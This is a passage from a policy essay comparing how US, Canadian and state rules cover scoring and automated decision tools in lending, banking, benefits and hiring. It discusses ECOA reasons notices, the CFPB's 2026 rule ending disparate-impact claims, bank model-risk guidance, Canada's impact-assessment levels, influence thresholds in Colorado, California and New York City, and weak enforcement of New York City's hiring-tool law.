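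The difference matters mainly for age. A statistically sound system may score an applicant's age, as long as it doesn't count being 62 or older against her. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess something else, such as how long her income will last. A tree ensemble and a scorecard must meet the same four conditions, so the test depends on evidence that the score works and has little to do with the model's sophistication.

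A lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days, and either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the minimum score isn't specific enough. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In hypothetical cases, the two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

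| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 15 | 35 | 20 | 27 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | 18 | 30 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 25 | 5 | 24 | 4 |

One method ranks payment history first and the other ranks time in the job first, and the lender may use either. So even a plain scorecard doesn't produce a single correct explanation, though the interactions in a tree ensemble make the choice harder.

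Lenders have sent these notices for about half a century, which is good evidence that they can comply when they use simple scores, but weaker evidence that the notices are accurate. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, reported that its examiners had told some lenders to test the methods they used to select the reasons.

### The end of the effects test

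Until 2026, Regulation B also recognised that a lender could discriminate without intending to. Suppose a lender uses a score that does not take race into account, and accepts 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Under the "effects test", also called disparate impact, the lender would have to show that the score met a legitimate business need. The lender could still lose if another method would meet that need equally well with a smaller gap in acceptance rates.

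The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer-law group. In April 2026 the CFPB finalised a rule that removes it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule's effective date is 21 July, and the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of which opposed it.

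Four organisations sued the CFPB on 27 May, arguing that it had exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The lead plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance, says the change makes harmful lending algorithms more likely. *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*, in National Mortgage News, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, but quotes a lawyer who expected the court to delay the rule anyway.

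The change affects simple and complex models equally. In the study of 9.4 million mortgages, the regression and the random forest both produced racial gaps without using race as an input. Without the effects test, ECOA covers such a gap only if the lender treated people differently because of their race, which is much harder to show from a model's results. Mortgage lenders also have to obey the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. ECOA's trigger is unchanged, but the law now requires less once the trigger applies, and a better definition of the covered tools would not have prevented that.

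### Bank models and the combined rule

American bank supervisors base oversight on both stakes and technique. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, usually known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates, which covered both scorecards and neural networks. The more that depended on a model and the more complex it was, the more closely a bank was expected to check it.

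On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced that text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the basic structure. A model's materiality depends on how much of the bank's business relies on its output and on what the output is for. Its inherent risk depends on its complexity, assumptions and data. A bank may need only to list an immaterial model and monitor whether it becomes important. It should test material models more rigorously, and more rigorously still if they are complex.

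The supervisors give no formula, but multiplying materiality by complexity captures the idea. If materiality is rated from 0 to 10 and complexity from 1 to 3, a regression that approves mortgages might get 9 × 1 = 9 units of checking, and a tree ensemble that does the same job 9 × 3 = 27. A neural network that predicts how much cash a branch will need gets only 1 × 3 = 3. Complexity adds little checking when the stakes are low and much more when they are high. Exempting regressions amounts to giving them a complexity of zero, so they get no checking however high the stakes are.

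The clearest version of a combined rule uses the stakes to determine whether a model must be checked, and the model's technique to determine how. Someone would have to examine the data, the choice of outcome and the errors for different groups in both mortgage models. Because the ensemble is flexible, it would also need further tests, such as checking whether refitting it changes many decisions.

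The bank guidance has a serious defect as a way to protect borrowers, because it defines model risk as the possible financial consequences of relying on a model. Suppose a bank relies on a faulty score and refuses 2,000 reliable borrowers, losing $500 of profit on each. That $1 million loss is immaterial to a bank with $40 billion in assets, but 2,000 people have gone without a loan. A legislator who borrowed the guidance's structure would have to measure materiality by the effects on the people the model scores.

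The 2026 text also makes coverage depend on technique again. A model now has to be "complex", and the text excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-moving. The guidance would therefore cover neither a calculation like Robodebt's division by 26 nor a chatbot that assessed loan applications, though banks should still control such tools in other ways. It probably still covers ordinary scorecards, because the supervisors say the principles apply to traditional statistical models, but a bank could argue that its scorecard isn't "complex".

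It is also unclear how much the guidance can make a bank do. A bank will face no "supervisory criticism" just for ignoring it, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Davis Polk (2026) describe it as more principles-based than its predecessor. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

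Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance. Outsiders can't measure how well they followed it, because examination results are confidential. German banks argue that existing model governance makes new duties unnecessary. The American change is a reason for caution about that argument, since supervisors can relax such governance without a vote by legislators.

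### A benefits system in Canada

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making is the best test of the fear that rules that follow the decision would cover ordinary spreadsheets. It applies to any automated system that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Bello y Villarino and colleagues call it the "standout exception" among frameworks that otherwise apply only to AI. The directive lists rule-based systems and regression alongside machine learning, and it excludes systems that a department is still testing. It covers a points table that helps an official decide a claim, but not a spreadsheet of office supplies, which isn't used to make decisions about clients.

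Suppose a department plans to use software to decide who gets a disability supplement. The software adds up points for medical and work history, approves applicants with at least 12 and refuses the rest. Before using it, the department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The questions cover who the decisions affect, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, where the data come from, and whether the algorithm is secret or hard to explain. A system's technique can therefore raise its score on the assessment, but using a simple method doesn't exempt it from the directive.

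The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines a level from I to IV. The main duties in the original directive were as follows, though the government has since amended some details.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Outside review | None | One reviewer, or an equivalent | One reviewer, or an equivalent | Two reviewers, or equivalents |
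| Public information | None | Plain-language notice | Description of how the system works | Description of how the system works |
| Who makes the final decision | Software may | Software may | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, for common results | On request after a refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

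Suppose the benefits system scores 55%, which puts it at Level III. The questionnaire also awards points for safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks and a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may reduce its impact score by 15%. That reduction lowers the system's score to about 47% and moves it to Level II, so the software may now refuse disabled claimants without a person making the final decision.

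Letting a promised appeal lower a decision's grade is circular. The reduction is fairly small and matters only near a boundary between grades, but leaving safeguards out of the score would be safer.

Compliance is harder to assess. In 2024 a group led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when federal departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Those figures don't give a compliance rate, because some of the tools predate the directive and others make no administrative decisions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that departments missed some assessments or interpreted the scope narrowly. Departments grade their own systems, and the directive is an internal policy that a refused claimant can't easily enforce. The directive also covers only the federal government, while provinces run the criminal courts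 that hear most bail cases and the agencies that investigate families.

The directive probably shows that a technique-neutral rule need not overload officials with paperwork. So few assessments have been published that departments seem more likely to be doing too little than too much.

### How much influence is enough

Colorado has replaced a law about AI with one about automated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act covered AI systems that made important decisions or were a "substantial factor" in them, meaning their output helped with a decision and could alter the result. The Act never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado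 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The technology must also "materially influence" a decision in a listed field, such as lending or employment. Its output does so if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

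California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but they cover a system only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a system meets this test if a business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who spends 72 seconds on each file would probably fail the review requirement.

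New York City's hiring-tool law, in force since 2023, falls between the two. It applies when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

The wording makes a large difference. Take an employer that scores job applicants by computer and uses the score in one of three ways.

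| Rule | The score rejects people by itself | The score and an interview count equally | A manager reviews the whole file and agrees with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, "substantially replace" | Covered | Not covered if the interviewer can interpret the score and change the result | Not covered |
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
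| Colorado 2024, "substantial factor" | Covered if it is AI | Covered if it is AI | Probably covered if it is AI |
| Colorado 2026, "materially influence" | Covered | Covered | Depends on the final regulations |

The equal-weight case is close to an example from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August. In that example, an employer has to tell a rejected candidate that an automated score counted as much as her interviewers' scores. In New York the same employer would have no such duty, and an employer whose score outweighed the interview could avoid the duty by cutting the score's weight from 51% to 50%.

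Industry groups want Colorado to move closer to California. *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asks the state to accept that software which only sorts cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That can't be true in general, because if software approves most applications at once and sends the rest to an officer, the software determines which applicants lose an instant approval and may be refused.

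The August draft offered two tests of influence. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* warns that the choice between them would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools were covered. Colorado chose the second test in an interim draft on 6 October. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), that draft presumes influence whenever a decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision matched it. A company can rebut the presumption with evidence that, for example, the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Colorado does not appear to have published final regulations by early December.

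Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it also covers decisions a trained reviewer would have reached alone. He has a point. If an officer follows a score in 100 refusals and would have refused 90 of those people anyway, the presumption covers those 90 cases as well as the 10 that the score changed. But nobody can tell from the files which 10 the score changed, and only the company can collect the evidence, so it makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company. Being covered also requires fairly little of the company in each case, mainly a notice, an explanation and a chance of review.

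### Calculators and spreadsheets

Colorado's legislators wrote exceptions into their law to address the worry about spreadsheets. The law excludes calculators altogether. It also excludes spreadsheets that a person has to analyse, unless they use machine learning or a large AI model built with it.

The exclusion for spreadsheets brings back the question that the new law was meant to avoid. Suppose a loan officer types an applicant's facts into a spreadsheet that contains the weights of a logistic regression, then reads off the risk. The spreadsheet needs a person to interpret it, so whether it is excluded depends on whether it uses machine learning. A computer fitted the weights to old loans, but the spreadsheet only adds them up. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts, just as European banks have argued about the AI Act. The law would cover the same formula if a vendor sold it as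 a web application, because the exclusion wouldn't apply.

California handles the same problem better. It excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making. The exception depends on what the spreadsheet does in the decision, so a company can't avoid the rules by moving its formula to a different program. California could adopt that condition more easily because its threshold is so high, but Colorado could do something similar by excluding only spreadsheets that do not materially influence a listed decision.

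Crenshaw asks for a wider exception. He wants Colorado to confirm that its law does not cover tools that apply preset human criteria, such as eligibility thresholds and "if-then" cut-offs, because these tools exercise no discretion. That would exempt most of the unsophisticated tools that do harm. A benefits program that refuses everyone below 12 points is an if-then rule, and the people it refuses are in a difficult position because it has no discretion to make exceptions.

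The law has better ways to avoid covering trivial tools, none of which depends on how the software works. It excludes low-stakes and routine processes such as scheduling, as well as advertising and spell-checking. It also excludes tools that only organise information for a person to read, unless they produce something like a score.

### Hiring tools in New York

New York City has the longest record of enforcing an influence test, and that record is discouraging. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor compares selection rates. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum for this ratio.

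The definition in New York City's Local Law 144, quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), includes both statistical modelling and machine learning. The city's rules narrow this to techniques in which a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights. That covers a fitted regression but not a points table a manager drew up, so coverage under this law also depends on a technical test, though one that is easy to meet.

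In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the tool's scores did not outweigh every other criterion. Employers make that judgement privately, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is complying.

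The state comptroller then audited the city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and found mistakes in the agency's compliance reviews. The auditors re-examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate. The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025).

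The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe $44,000. But if the agency catches one violation in 17, the expected fine is about $2,600, and it is lower still for an employer that the agency never reviews. Many employers could save money by skipping the audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

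### Lists, grades and inspectors

New York's law ran into trouble because employers could classify themselves out of it unseen and the city did little to check, not because it covered too many spreadsheets. This suggests that writing a stakes-based rule should begin with the decision itself, which an inspector can verify from outside.

A list of decisions makes it easy to tell who is covered. Colorado's includes education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits, so a lender can tell that it is covered without a statistician's help. But the list does not name bail, sentencing or child-protection investigations, where a wrong score can do some of the worst harm, and California's rules also leave out insurance and government services. Colorado treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate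 law on insurance algorithms, and it exempts many health-care organisations. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects that many of the companies most likely to use such tools are exempt.

Once a decision is on the list, the duties should increase with the stakes, as in Canada. Colorado mostly doesn't grade them. A company must give notice before it uses a covered tool. After a refusal or a similar setback, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role and tell the person about her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for human review, though it must provide the review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The August draft would add the principal reasons and the person's score. (A lender that already sends an adequate notice under ECOA need not send another, which answers the complaint about duplicate paperwork.)

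These duties help someone with a wrong entry in her file, but they would rarely expose an error that affects everyone, such as the wrong points in PATTERN, which consultants found by examining the data and the code. The 2024 law would have required companies to conduct impact assessments, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement dropped them. Colorado therefore widened its trigger but reduced the duties that follow. For the most serious decisions on the list, legislators could restore an assessment before use and base its contents on the technique used, as under the combined rule.

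A test of influence is still necessary, because software can be used in a listed decision without affecting the outcome. A regulator should be able to apply the test without trusting the company's own account. A presumption that the company has to rebut, like Colorado's, makes this possible, unlike New York's comparison of weights inside the employer's own process.

Colorado's law is weakest on enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before being sued, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. ECOA lets applicants sue lenders directly. Colorado's legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year of the new work, assuming it would need four-tenths of one employee. Crenshaw reports that the department plans to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". From 2028 the attorney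 general must publish how many cases the office brought and how many companies missed the deadline for corrections.

A public register would help a small office more than a longer list of duties. Every organisation that uses a score in a listed decision would enter the tool's name, the decision and the number of people scored, whatever the technique. This might take an hour, even if the tool is a spreadsheet. Some organisations would still leave their tools out, as some employers in New York probably did, but an inspector could compare the register with vendors' customer lists instead of guessing whether an unregistered organisation uses a tool.
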